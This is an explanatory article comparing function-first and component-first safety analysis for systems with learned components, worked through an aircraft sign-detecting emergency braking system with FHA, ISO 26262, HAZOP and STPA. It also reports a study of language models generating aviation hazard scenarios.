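# Function-first and component-first safety design for systems with learned components

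## Functions, components, hazards and failures

Safety engineering aims to keep technical systems from harming people, property or the environment. In function-first design, engineers start with what the system must do and the harm that could follow if it goes wrong, then work out what each part has to do. In component-first design, they start with how each part can fail or how well it performs, then work out the effect on the whole system. Engineers more often call these approaches top-down and bottom-up, or system safety and reliability engineering. Large projects generally use both. The order matters more when one of the parts is a machine-learned model, such as a neural network that finds objects in camera images, because nobody can fully specify what it should do on every input.

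*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses the example of an aircraft emergency braking system, adapted from earlier research. A camera on the aircraft films the way ahead during taxiing, and a neural network searches each image for the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas of an airport. Further processing confirms a sign if enough of the network's outputs for twelve images are positive, then passes the result to a controller, which alerts the crew. The controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves this function out and treats the system as a backup to the pilots, who are themselves responsible for spotting the sign and slowing down.

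### The basic terms

*System Design Analysis* (1982), a US Federal Aviation Administration advisory circular that later versions have replaced, defines a function as "each particular purpose performed by a system, subsystem, unit or part". Warning the crew that a restricted area is near is a function of the braking system, and detecting the sign is a smaller function within it. A component is a bounded part that carries out one or more functions, such as the camera, the controller, or the network together with the processing around it. Safety engineers often count the people who operate a system as components too.

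The same circular defines a failure as the inability of a system or part to perform within previously specified limits. Some failures don't affect the aircraft. Others can produce a failure condition, aviation's term for a hazardous loss or malfunction of a function. Pai considers two failure conditions for the braking system: the alert fails to appear while the crew is unaware of the danger, or the alert malfunctions.

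Other industries use the term hazard for a system state that leads to harm under some conditions in the system's surroundings. A taxiing aircraft whose crew has not noticed a No Entry sign is in a hazardous state even if the taxiway beyond is empty. Any resulting harm is called an accident or a loss. Distinguishing hazards from accidents is useful because a designer has some control over the system's state but very little over what else is on the taxiway.

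Reliability is the probability that a part will perform its intended function for a given time under stated conditions. Safety is harder to define. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines it in her book *Engineering a Safer World* as the absence of accidents. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that no system is perfectly safe, and counts one as safe when its risk, a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, falls below the level that society tolerates. Leveson's definition is an ideal, but a regulator can apply the National Academies' definition. Both judge safety by harm, whereas reliability depends on whether a part meets its requirements. Leveson points out that if a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, nobody would say that the brakes had failed.

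### Reliable parts, unsafe systems

Leveson's standard example of the difference between reliability and safety is a pressurised tank. Strengthening the tank so that it bursts only at a pressure far above its working pressure makes it burst less often. This raises its mean time between failures, so by the usual measure it is more reliable. But when it does burst, the pressure inside is higher and the explosion does more damage. Whether the change makes people safer depends on how these two effects balance, which testing the walls can't show.

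The textbook chapter *Safety* extends the example to a tank of flammable gas with a valve that releases some of the gas whenever the pressure gets too high. This tank can have thinner, less reliable walls and still be safer than the thick-walled one, because the pressure seldom gets high enough for a rupture to do great harm. The valve reduces the hazard without making the walls more reliable. However, the released gas creates a new problem that the designer must also address.

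*White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England in which no component failed. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all its controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day, the computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water when a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as required, which left the water at a trickle. The reactor overheated, and the relief valve lifted and released the contents into the atmosphere. More reliable parts would not have helped, but the accident would have been prevented by a rule that the water valve must open before the catalyst valve.

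NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in much the same way. Its landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded, which was normal and expected. The onboard software treated the signals as a touchdown, as specified, and shut off the descent engines too early.

A system can also be safe even if its parts often fail, provided it is built to fail into a harmless state. Leveson notes that human operators have repeatedly averted accidents by ignoring a procedure that was wrong for the circumstances, although departing from procedure counts as unreliable behavior. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) illustrates the general point with a valve in a plant. An engineer can judge the valve's reliability by examining it, but whether the plant is acceptably safe depends on how the valve relates to everything around it.

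### The two orders of work

In function-first design, an engineer would typically:

1. state what the system must do, and in what surroundings;
2. ask how each function could go wrong, and how bad the consequences would be;
3. choose an arrangement of parts that keeps the system out of the hazardous states, or gets it out again;
4. derive from the hazards what each component must do and how often it may fall short;
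5. check the components against those requirements, and the whole system against the hazards.

In component-first design, the sequence is closer to this:

1. list the parts;
2. for each part, list the ways it can fail, or measure how well it performs;
3. trace each failure upward to its effect on the system;
4. improve, duplicate or replace the parts whose failures matter most;
5. combine the figures for the parts into a figure for the system.

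The 1982 circular describes top-down analysis as "how could it happen" and bottom-up analysis as "what happens if". In a top-down analysis of the braking system, analysts work out how a crew could reach a restricted area without a warning. The possible causes include a missed sign, but also a dead camera, a fault in the controller and an alert that nobody notices. In a bottom-up analysis, they work out what happens if the network misses a sign.

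Component-first design usually uses failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table of the ways each part can fail, with the effects traced upward. Function-first design usually uses a fault tree, a logic diagram that breaks an unwanted event into combinations of lower-level events. The FAA expected manufacturers to join the two, with the failures from the FMEA serving as the lowest events in the fault tree. Its current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), has engineers look for failure conditions by considering failures of the whole airplane's functions, of each system's functions and of individual equipment. The two orders are therefore compatible in daily practice, and differ in which analysis sets the requirements and which one checks them.

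### Where they came from

Reliability engineering grew out of military electronics after the Second World War, when the military was adding equipment faster than it could maintain it. Reliability engineers aimed to reduce failure rates, and the methods Leveson lists are spare and parallel units, safety margins, running parts below their rated load, and replacing them on a schedule. FMEA belongs to this tradition, as does the habit of treating an accident as the end of a chain of failures.

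System safety came out of the American ballistic missile programmes of the 1950s. Those projects made every designer and manager responsible for safety but put nobody in charge of it, so problems at the boundaries between parts went unnoticed. Four of the Air Force's 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during testing within eighteen months of the missiles becoming operational. One silo was lost because the designers had sized the counterweights of its elevator only for raising a fuelled missile to fire it, without considering that the missile would have to be lowered, still full of fuel, after an exercise. On the first attempt to lower one, the drive mechanism failed with five feet to go. Even a flawless FMEA of the elevator's parts could have missed this problem, because the designers had left out a function.

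The repairs would have cost so much that the military retired the whole weapon system. The Air Force published the first military specification for system safety in 1962, and the Minuteman missile became the first weapon with a formal system safety programme under contract. Engineers developed fault trees to cope with projects of that complexity. The Defense Department followed with a standard, MIL-STD-882, in 1969.

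Leveson has since done the most to turn this tradition into a general theory and a method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), that treats safety as a problem of control. *Engineering a Safer World* calls FMEA and similar bottom-up techniques "not appropriate for safety analysis", and finds even fault trees inadequate if they deal only with component failures. Civil aviation is a difficult case for so broad a claim, because it relies heavily on reliability targets for components yet has few fatal accidents. The National Academies put the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flight sectors, or one fatal accident in about 25,000 years of daily flying. Leveson attributes this record to the slow pace of change in airliner designs, which keeps lessons from past accidents valid, and says that accident rates rose when manufacturers introduced new technology such as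 fly-by-wire controls. If she is right, the aviation record gives little reassurance about learned components, which have almost no service history.

### What a learned component is

A learned component is a bounded part of a system that contains one or more machine-learned models and the processing needed to run them. In the braking system, it consists of the network, the step that prepares video for the network, and the step that confirms a detection. The model is a mathematical function f that maps an input from a space X (here, the possible images) to an output in a space Y (sign or no sign). Programmers write ordinary software from a specification, whereas a learning algorithm produces f by adjusting the model's numerical parameters, often many millions of them, until the model makes few errors on a set of examples.

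Engineers use machine learning because they lack a complete specification for the task. If they had one, they could program it and would not need to train a model. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. People can recognise pedestrians on sight, but no list of necessary and sufficient conditions covers a child in a costume, a man behind a pushchair and a woman bending to tie a shoe.

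Salay and Czarnecki argue that training examples are not a specification, because a specification covers every case in its scope, possibly an infinite number, and a training set covers only the cases it contains. The examples may also not represent what the system will meet in use. Dangerous situations tend to be rare, so they seldom appear in the data, and conditions can change after the data is collected. Training does not verify the model either, since it fits the model to those same examples.

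The gap in specification is only partial. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), which examines the main automotive safety standard, observes that engineers can state the high-level requirement ("identify pedestrians") completely and trace it to the hazards it guards against. They can also specify what data to collect, and write down partial truths, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, to filter out some false detections. But nobody can write the intermediate rule that leads from pixels to the right answer. Salay and Czarnecki weighted the methods that the standard recommends by the strength of the recommendation, and found that only about half of those for verification and half of those for testing remain usable without a specification, even if engineers can interpret the model's inner workings.

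Without a specification, it is hard to say what counts as a failure. By Leveson's definition, a part with no stated or assumed requirements cannot fail. Pai instead assumes a true function g that gives the required answer for every input, and calls f wrong wherever it differs from g. Because g is usually unknown, engineers can compare f with human judgements on a sample of images to estimate how often it will be wrong on images it has never processed. Theory can give a probabilistic bound on this generalisation error, but the National Academies warn that the assumptions behind such bounds do not hold in practice.

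### The same wrong answer every time

Mechanical and electrical parts wear out or break at unpredictable times, but a large number of them will fail at a fairly steady rate. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) stresses that hardware techniques such as FMEA rest on measured random failures of this kind. A model that has stopped learning, by contrast, always returns the same answer for the same image, so if that answer is wrong, it is wrong every time. Redundancy protects only against random failure, so it does not help to install a second copy of the model, which would make the same mistake.

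Pai can still define a probability of failure for such a model:

Pr(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr(x), summed over all inputs x in X

Here 1_f(x) equals 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and Pr(x) is the probability that x occurs. Only the input, what the camera happens to film, is random in this formula, because the model is wrong on a fixed set of inputs. The failure probability can therefore change a great deal when the aircraft moves from an airport with fresh signs to one with faded signs, even though the network is the same. That is why engineers attach such figures to an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the component has to work.

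Hardware techniques are unsuitable for a fixed network like the sign detector because its failure rate in one setting, unlike a pump's, cannot be applied to another. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments* rejects these techniques for a different reason, that machine-learned models are non-deterministic, but this does not apply to a fixed network.

### Does accuracy tell anyone about safety?

Developers usually report a model's quality as a figure such as accuracy, the share of test inputs it gets right. In the component-first view, this figure measures reliability, and improving it makes the system safer if nothing else changes, because fewer mistakes mean fewer chances of an accident. In the function-first view, the figure can't be used to judge safety until someone has worked out which mistakes lead to which hazards. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the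 function-first view to benchmark scores in general, including scores for fairness, robustness and alignment. They argue that these are testable properties of a component, necessary for responsible design but insufficient to establish safety.

Suppose that two sign detectors each miss one per cent of the images in a test set. The first misses isolated images, so a run of twelve images of the same sign nearly always contains enough detections to raise the alert. The second misses every image of a sign in low sun, and these images make up one per cent of the test set. Although the two have the same accuracy, the second detector would leave an aircraft's crew without a warning at the same sign on every clear evening.

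The National Academies call a 5 per cent error rate excellent on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark, but note that critical subsystems can require failure rates below one in a billion. They conclude that statistical learning alone essentially cannot close the gap. The contrast is a fair warning, but the two rates measure different things. The ImageNet rate is the share of images the system gets wrong, while in aviation the required failure rate is the probability, per hour of flight, of a failure condition of the aircraft. To convert one to the other, an engineer needs to know how many images the system processes in an hour, whether errors cluster, and what the rest of the system does after a mistake.

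The rest of a system can greatly affect its safety even when the learned components stay the same. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) simulated cars that used two existing vision networks to follow their lane and keep their distance. They took 45 scenarios in which the cars had violated a safety requirement and added a step between the networks and the controller. This step works out which real situations could have produced a given estimate and has the car act on the riskiest of them. The networks were unchanged and no more accurate than before, but the cars now stayed safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios, with travel time increasing by an average of 2.8 per cent. The other 12 fell outside what the added step had learned from data about the networks' errors. The results come from simulations of one driving task.

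An accuracy figure can still support a safety argument if someone has first established how much accuracy the system needs. Pai therefore starts with the tolerable frequency of lost alerts and uses it to calculate the share of images in which the network may miss a sign.

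## Listing the system's functions and classifying their hazards

Pai starts from a tolerable frequency of lost alerts, which comes from a functional hazard assessment (FHA). In an FHA, analysts list a system's functions, ask how each can go wrong, and classify the effects by severity. They prepare the FHA before the design is settled and update it as the design develops.

The FAA says an FHA examines the "operational vulnerabilities of systems" rather than the details of their implementation. This makes the method usable for learned components, because an engineer can work out what may happen to an aircraft if its crew gets no warning, even if nobody has specified how a network should recognise a sign. Similarly, the FAA notes that systems that predict windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction, may have complex software, but their potential failures are false alerts, misleading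 information and loss of the ability to predict windshear.

### From functions to failure conditions

Analysts first state each function without naming the part that will perform it. For the braking system, a suitable function is "warn the crew before the aircraft enters a restricted area". "Detect No Entry signs in camera images" is a poor starting point because it describes a solution. Analysts who start from it will ask what happens if the network misses a sign, but they may never consider a restricted area whose sign has blown down. They will also have ruled out other designs, such as comparing the aircraft's position with an airport map. Sign detection becomes a suitable function at the next level of the analysis, once the designers have chosen a camera. According to the FAA, failure conditions at the level of the whole airplane do not depend on how its systems work, so this part of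 the analysis stays valid if the designers later replace the camera.

The next step is to define the operating conditions. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports an FHA for a hypothetical system that uses neural networks to keep an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. The method covers eight phases of flight, from standing at the gate to landing, and uses a separate worksheet line for each phase in which a failure would have a different severity. Only taxiing matters for the braking system, but the analysts would still have to decide which airports, weather, light and taxi speeds to include.

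The analysts then ask how each function could go wrong. The crew might get no warning, a warning when no restricted area is near, or a warning too late to be useful. The FAA also has analysts consider functions together, because failure conditions that are minor or major individually can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination.

For each failure condition, the analysts describe the worst credible effect on the aircraft, its crew, its passengers and people on the ground. To keep the effect credible, they combine aggravating factors, such as bad weather and an overloaded crew, only if they expect those factors to occur together. Pai names two harms that the braking system should help to prevent: an aircraft entering a prohibited area, such as a taxiway meant for traffic in the other direction, and an aircraft leaving the taxiway system for a surface not meant for aircraft, such as a road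 that crosses it. Finally, the analysts assign a severity and record the reason for it.

Other industries extend the procedure. Shefa and Topcu (2025), in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*, describe a generic six-step version in which analysts also look for causes, estimate the likelihood of each and recommend countermeasures. They find that FHA, like FMEA, depends on the analyst's subjective judgement and is poor at finding failures that emerge from unforeseen interactions between components. The FAA also says that an FHA needs experienced engineering judgement to be complete, and it asks manufacturers to consult the certification authority early.

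### What severity determines

In civil aviation, the severity of a failure condition determines its highest acceptable probability, called the safety objective. Severity also determines the development assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously engineers must develop the function and the items that perform it.

| Severity | Typical worst effect | Acceptable average probability per flight hour | DAL |
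|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins, significant extra workload, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
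| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins, slight extra workload, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less (reference value) | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The FAA calls the strictest probability "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects the condition to occur in the entire operating life of all airplanes of the type. For a catastrophic condition, the manufacturer must show both that the calculated probability is low enough and that no single failure can cause the condition. The figures are guidelines, and the FAA may accept a calculated value that exceeds them by a factor of two or three. It requires no calculation for minor conditions, and regards current transport airplanes as meeting the standard if their makers follow accepted industry practice.

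Aviation needs both columns because engineers can estimate how often hardware breaks, whereas a programming error is present from the start. Engineers rely on a disciplined process to find and remove such errors. Pai explains that this is why they have applied numerical objectives only to hardware, while software gets a DAL. A learned component runs as software but gives wrong answers at a measurable rate, and Pai expects regulators to require both a DAL and a numerical objective for it.

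Two systems that use similar technology can end up at opposite ends of the table. Both the braking system and Paul and colleagues' runway system pass camera images through neural networks. The runway system's outputs help steer an aircraft that has just landed. Paul and colleagues list two failure conditions for it, loss of steering and incorrect steering, and class both as catastrophic, which calls for level A. The braking system's failure conditions are minor, which corresponds to level D.

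### The sequence from aircraft to parts and back

Aircraft manufacturers commonly organise this work according to ARP4761A, a set of guidelines that the standards body SAE International published in December 2023. It has six main assessments:

1. In the aircraft FHA, analysts examine the functions of the whole aircraft, identify failure conditions and set safety objectives.
2. In the preliminary aircraft safety assessment, they examine the proposed architecture, derive safety requirements and allocate DALs.
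3. In the system FHA, they repeat the first step for the functions of each system.
4. In the preliminary system safety assessment, they work out how failures inside the system could produce each failure condition, often with a fault tree, and divide the safety objective among the parts.
5. In the system safety assessment, they check the finished design of each system against its objectives, using evidence such as failure rates from an FMEA.
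6. In the aircraft safety assessment, they do the same for the aircraft as a whole.

The first four assessments go from functions down to parts, and the last two go back up. Alongside them, analysts look for common-cause failures, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail. They also revisit earlier assessments when the design changes.

### The braking system and its failure conditions

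The braking system first appeared in the case study *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). In Pai's adaptation, the camera feeds the learned component, whose output goes to the emergency braking controller. The controller decides whether to send an alert, which the flight warning system presents to the crew. The original study placed the step that confirms a sign in the controller, but Pai moves it into the learned component because it is inseparable from detecting signs.

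The system has little time to recognise a sign. The designers assume that the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (about 15 metres per second) and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, that the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and that the system must detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. At 30 knots, the aircraft would travel about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 metres while it brakes. By this simple calculation, the system has only 19 metres, or little more than a second, to recognise the sign. The system's parts also form a single chain, so the loss or malfunction of any one can stop the alert.

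Dmitriev and colleagues classed both failure conditions of the alert, loss and malfunction, as MINOR, with a safety objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai keeps these values but finds an error in how the earlier analysis divided up the failures. A malfunction can produce an unneeded alert or omit a needed one. The earlier FHA listed only the unneeded alert as a malfunction, and its fault tree treated the missing alert as loss of the alert function. Pai points out that an alert can be missing even when the braking system and the flight warning system both work.

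| What goes wrong | Is the equipment working? | Earlier analysis | Pai's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system cannot give an alert | No | Loss | Loss |
| The system gives an alert with no restricted area near | Yes | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| The system gives no alert although one is needed | Yes | Loss | Malfunction |

The third row matters most for a learned component because it covers missed signs. A self-test might detect a dead camera and warn the crew that the system is out of service. It would find nothing wrong with a network that had just missed a sign, because the network would be running normally. Designers who counted missed signs as loss of function could easily conclude that better hardware or a self-test would deal with them.

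The correction doesn't change the numbers here because Pai retains the original objectives and both failure conditions are MINOR. The same mistake would be more serious in a system where loss and malfunction differ in severity. For example, an altimeter that goes blank is usually less dangerous than one that shows the wrong height.

A weakness in a network can also cause either kind of failure, depending on the design around it. In Paul and colleagues' runway system, a filter rejects images unlike those the network was trained on. If the filter works, an unfamiliar image produces no output, which is a loss of function. But subtle distortions, such as noise or a slight tilt, can make the network return a wrong position, which is a malfunction.

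### How the car industry classifies hazards

Car makers use a different scheme, from the automotive standard ISO 26262. They classify hazardous events, each of which combines a hazard with a driving situation, and they give each event three grades:

- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries);
- exposure, from E0 (incredibly rare) to E4 (a situation that drivers meet very often);
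- controllability, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The three grades determine an automotive safety integrity level, from A to D. D is the strictest, unlike in aviation, where A is. If none of the grades is zero, adding the three numbers reproduces the standard's table: 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum requires only ordinary quality management.

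A lane-centring system might steer a car into oncoming traffic on an ordinary road. An analyst would probably grade this hazard S3, E4 and C3, which gives level D. If the designers limited the steering force so that nearly any driver could hold the car in its lane, the controllability rating would fall to C1 and the level to B.

The exposure grade has no direct equivalent in the aviation table. The FAA usually has analysts assume that an airplane will meet any condition it was designed for, such as flying in cloud, although it publishes accepted probabilities for some conditions. Automotive engineers can give a hazardous event a lower level because the situation is rare. This needs care with a learned component, because rare situations are also scarce in training data, and the network may have a high chance of getting them wrong.

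### Guide words and missed situations

The automotive scheme works only if analysts have thought of the right situations to grade. In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, guidance from the University of York, Hawkins notes that ISO 26262 suggests finding hazards with brainstorming, checklists, FMEA and field studies. Hawkins writes that none of these has proved particularly effective for automated driving, mainly because of the number and variety of situations to consider. A checklist contains only problems that somebody has already met, and a brainstorming session has no obvious point at which participants can say they have covered everything.

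Hawkins identifies two more systematic methods as the most common for automated driving: STPA, which the next section explains, and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Engineers developed HAZOP for chemical plants, combining each flow of material with guide words such as "more" and "less". For automated driving, Hawkins cites guide words for three kinds of activity. Those for perception are "no", "non-existent", "erroneous", "too large" and "too small". For the sign detector, "no" would prompt analysts to consider a sign that the detector misses, and "non-existent" a sign that it reports where there is none.

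HAZOP produces long lists. In one analysis of a lane-centring system, engineers applied seven guide words, including "loss of function", "intermittent" and "incorrect direction", to 24 functions, and identified 113 hazardous malfunctions from the 168 combinations. But the functions belonged to the system's components, and Hawkins notes that the analysis focused more on component malfunctions than on the vehicle's behaviour. HAZOP can therefore become a component-first method if analysts apply the guide words to components.

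Guide words also don't supply the driving situations, so analysts have to describe those separately. Hawkins calls it an open challenge to decide how detailed the descriptions should be. Descriptions that are too general may hide a dangerous combination of road, weather and traffic, while very detailed ones quickly become too numerous to analyse.

A learned component can perform badly in a situation that the FHA leaves out. Paul and colleagues report tests of small networks that estimate an aircraft's position on a runway from simulated camera images. A network trained only on afternoon images had a mean squared error of 3.3 on other afternoon images but 68.9 on night images. Training on morning, afternoon, overcast and night images reduced the night error to 15.7, still more than four times the error in any other condition. If an FHA for this system had covered only daylight landings, nobody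 would have had a reason to set a requirement for night landings. The designers of the Atlas silo elevator made the same kind of omission.

### The assumption of an alert human

Severity often depends on what the analysts expect people to do. The FAA lets them assign a lower severity when the crew can notice a failure and respond to it. However, they must also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and they may not use crew action as a substitute for proper design. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew errors. If the crew can recognise the problem and the necessary action does not overload them, analysts may assume that the crew will carry it out successfully. A small change in how analysts judge the crew can therefore lower the severity by a whole class.

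The braking system's MINOR rating depends on such a judgement. If the system is only a backup to the pilots, losing the alert reduces the safety margin only slightly, because an accident would also require the pilots to miss the sign.

However, the alert is useful only when the pilots have missed the sign, for example because they were distracted, and then they no longer provide protection. The argument for a MINOR rating is still reasonable if pilots rarely miss signs and their mistakes are unrelated to the system's, but neither is certain. Low sun or dirt on the sign could make both the pilots and the camera miss it, and pilots who have come to trust the alert may look for signs less carefully. The FAA treats cargo fires more strictly. Where a single system without a backup protects against such a fire, any one failure that removes the protection should meet the criteria for a major failure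 condition. However, pilots can't see a fire in the hold for themselves, as they can a No Entry sign.

Paul and colleagues consider two versions of their runway system, one in which a person can override the autopilot and one in which nobody can. They treat a failure as potentially catastrophic in both, partly because they wanted a demanding example. The choice is also prudent, because a pilot would have very little time to correct the steering of an aircraft that has just touched down. Controllability grades for cars also depend on whether a person can intervene in time. A grade of C1 may be fair for a driver with both hands on the wheel, but it is much harder to defend if the car has been driving itself for an hour, and in a car without a driver the grade should be C3.

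### Can language models suggest hazards?

Since an FHA can cover only the situations that its analysts think of, researchers have tried using language models to generate more. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, HaGen. A user names an unwanted outcome, such as the crew having to take evasive action, and the model generates a combination of contributing factors and a short narrative of how they led to it. Each scenario comes with links to similar reports from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others voluntarily report incidents. HaGen is meant for identifying hazards in day-to-day operations, and its developers present it as a complement to an FHA. They leave severity classification to qualified analysts.

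Mascia and colleagues tested three small models with and without fine-tuning (further training, here on 1,000 past reports), using prompts that contained either no examples or three past reports. Each of the twelve configurations produced 200 scenarios, 20 for each of ten outcomes. The table shows the share of scenarios that were invalid because they broke the required format, used disallowed values or had the wrong outcome.

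| Model | No examples | Three examples | Fine-tuned, no examples | Fine-tuned, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 13% | 97% | 12% |
| Ministral-8B | 47% | 23% | 98% | 81% |
| Phi-3.5 | 39% | 43% | 86% | 81% |

Fine-tuning made the results much worse in nearly every case. Adding examples increased the share of valid scenarios by about 52 per cent on average across all configurations, but most of this gain came from the fine-tuned Llama model. Without fine-tuning, examples helped only Ministral.

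A valid scenario can still be unrealistic, so the researchers compared each scenario with 1,993 reports that they had set aside. They measured the distance between its contributing factors and those of the most similar report, from 0 for identical factors to 1 for none in common. Llama without fine-tuning scored 0.80 with no examples and 0.54 with three. The researchers therefore preferred the version with examples, even though more of its scenarios were invalid. Its score did not differ significantly from those of six methods that select factors without a language model.

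A second version, HaGen+, combines the two approaches. An evolutionary algorithm selects the factors, and the language model writes only the narrative. This eliminated the invalid scenarios and cut the standard deviation of the narratives' realism scores from 0.12 to 0.02.

These results show that the tool can produce scenarios resembling past incidents, but not that it can find hazards analysts would have missed. A plausible scenario unlike anything in the reports would score badly, and no experts rated the output. The models date from 2024 and are far smaller than today's leading ones, so their failure rates are a poor guide to what current models could do. But better models would not fill the gaps in the reports. People report incidents they noticed and survived, so catastrophes are under-represented, and reports mostly about conventional aircraft probably contain few failures of learned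 components.

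## Finding unsafe control actions with STPA

An FHA can easily miss accidents in which every part meets its specification, like the one at the English chemical reactor. STPA, which treats safety as a control problem, covers these accidents as well as those that start with a broken part. Analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in certain circumstances, then ask why a person or machine might give them.

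In their handbook on the method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) divide it into four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions, meaning commands that lead to a hazard in a given context because someone or something gives them, withholds them, mistimes them or keeps them up for the wrong length of time.
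4. Build loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe control action could come about, or how a safe command could fail to take effect.

### Losses, hazards and control loops

A loss is anything the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, damage to an aircraft or a leak of private data. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts not to name components in a hazard, for the same reason that the functions in an FHA are described without them. For example, "aircraft leaves the taxiway" is a hazard, and "brake failure" is one possible cause of it. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. Analysts then invert each hazard to get a safety constraint, in this case that the aircraft must stay on the taxiway.

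The control structure consists of feedback loops, which analysts describe with a few terms:

- A controller is a person, organisation or machine that makes decisions in order to control something.
- A control action is a command that the controller gives.
- Feedback is the information that the controller gets back about the effects.
- A process model is the set of beliefs on which the controller acts, such as "the aircraft is on the ground". In a computer these are stored values, and in a person they are usually called a mental model.
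- A control algorithm is the rule or habit by which the controller chooses a control action, given its process model.

Controllers with more authority go higher in the diagram. Air traffic control is above the flight crew, the crew is above the aircraft's automation, and the automation is above the wheel brakes. An arrow from one to another shows only that a command can pass from the first to the second, which may not carry it out.

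Analysts use each controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. For instance, a brake controller that has to pulse the brakes during a skid must detect when the aircraft is skidding, so it needs the wheel speeds. Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a flaw, such as a controller that doesn't receive the feedback it needs.

Many accidents involve a process model that doesn't match reality. In 2012, a Tupolev aircraft landed so softly in a crosswind in Moscow that the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate. The automation's process model therefore still had the aircraft in the air, and the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after touchdown, stayed locked. The pilots' process model was also wrong. They expected the automation to deploy the reversers as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner, which pushed the aircraft forwards until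 it hit an embankment.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types of unsafe control action:

- not providing the command leads to a hazard;
- providing the command leads to a hazard;
- the command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the command stops too soon or lasts too long.

The second type includes commands of the wrong strength or direction, such as braking too weakly or on one side only. The last type applies only to continuous commands, such as steady pressure on the brakes.

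Each entry names the controller, the type, the command, the context and the resulting hazard. The context is essential because commands are unsafe only in some circumstances; engineers would not have included a command that was always unsafe. The context must also describe the real situation, as in "the controller brakes during a normal take-off". "The controller brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" is not a proper entry because the wrong belief is a cause, which belongs in the fourth step.

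Analysts keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a backup exists or a pilot would probably step in, because STPA is a worst-case analysis. In the FHA for the braking system, by contrast, analysts relied on the pilots when they rated a missing alert MINOR.

### An illustration with the braking command

The following analysis of the braking command, which Pai leaves out, is an illustration and not the work of Pai or the system's designers.

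The losses are death or injury and damage to aircraft. There are two hazards:

- H1: the aircraft enters a restricted area.
- H2: the aircraft stops where other traffic may hit it.

The crew is at the top of the control structure and can override the controller, which commands the wheel brakes. The learned component gives the controller information about what lies ahead. To brake at the right moment, the controller needs a process model that includes whether a restricted area is ahead, how far away it is, the aircraft's speed, and whether the crew is already slowing down.

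| Type | Unsafe control action | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The controller does not brake when the aircraft is heading into a restricted area and the crew is not slowing down (H1) | The controller must brake whenever the aircraft is heading into a restricted area and the crew is not slowing down |
| Provided | The controller brakes while the aircraft is crossing an active runway (H2) | The controller must not brake while the aircraft is crossing an active runway |
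| Too late | At 30 knots, the controller starts to brake less than 20 metres from the restricted area (H1) | At 30 knots, the controller must start to brake at least 20 metres before the restricted area |
| Stopped too soon | The controller releases the brakes while the aircraft is still rolling towards the restricted area (H1) | The controller must keep braking until the aircraft has stopped or the crew takes over |

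Enforcing the ban on braking on a runway requires information about whether the aircraft is on one. A sign detector can't provide this, so the controller needs another source, such as the aircraft's position on an airport map. Testing the network would not have revealed this gap in the design. The ban can also conflict with the requirement to brake before a restricted area if that area begins just beyond the runway. The designers would then have to decide which takes priority.

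The 20-metre limit is the braking distance from the earlier calculation. If the system detects a sign from 85 metres away and brakes without waiting for the pilot, it has 65 metres, or about four seconds, to decide. With a pilot in the loop, it had little more than one second. Automatic braking therefore makes the detector's task easier but makes a false detection more dangerous, because the aircraft may stop on a runway.

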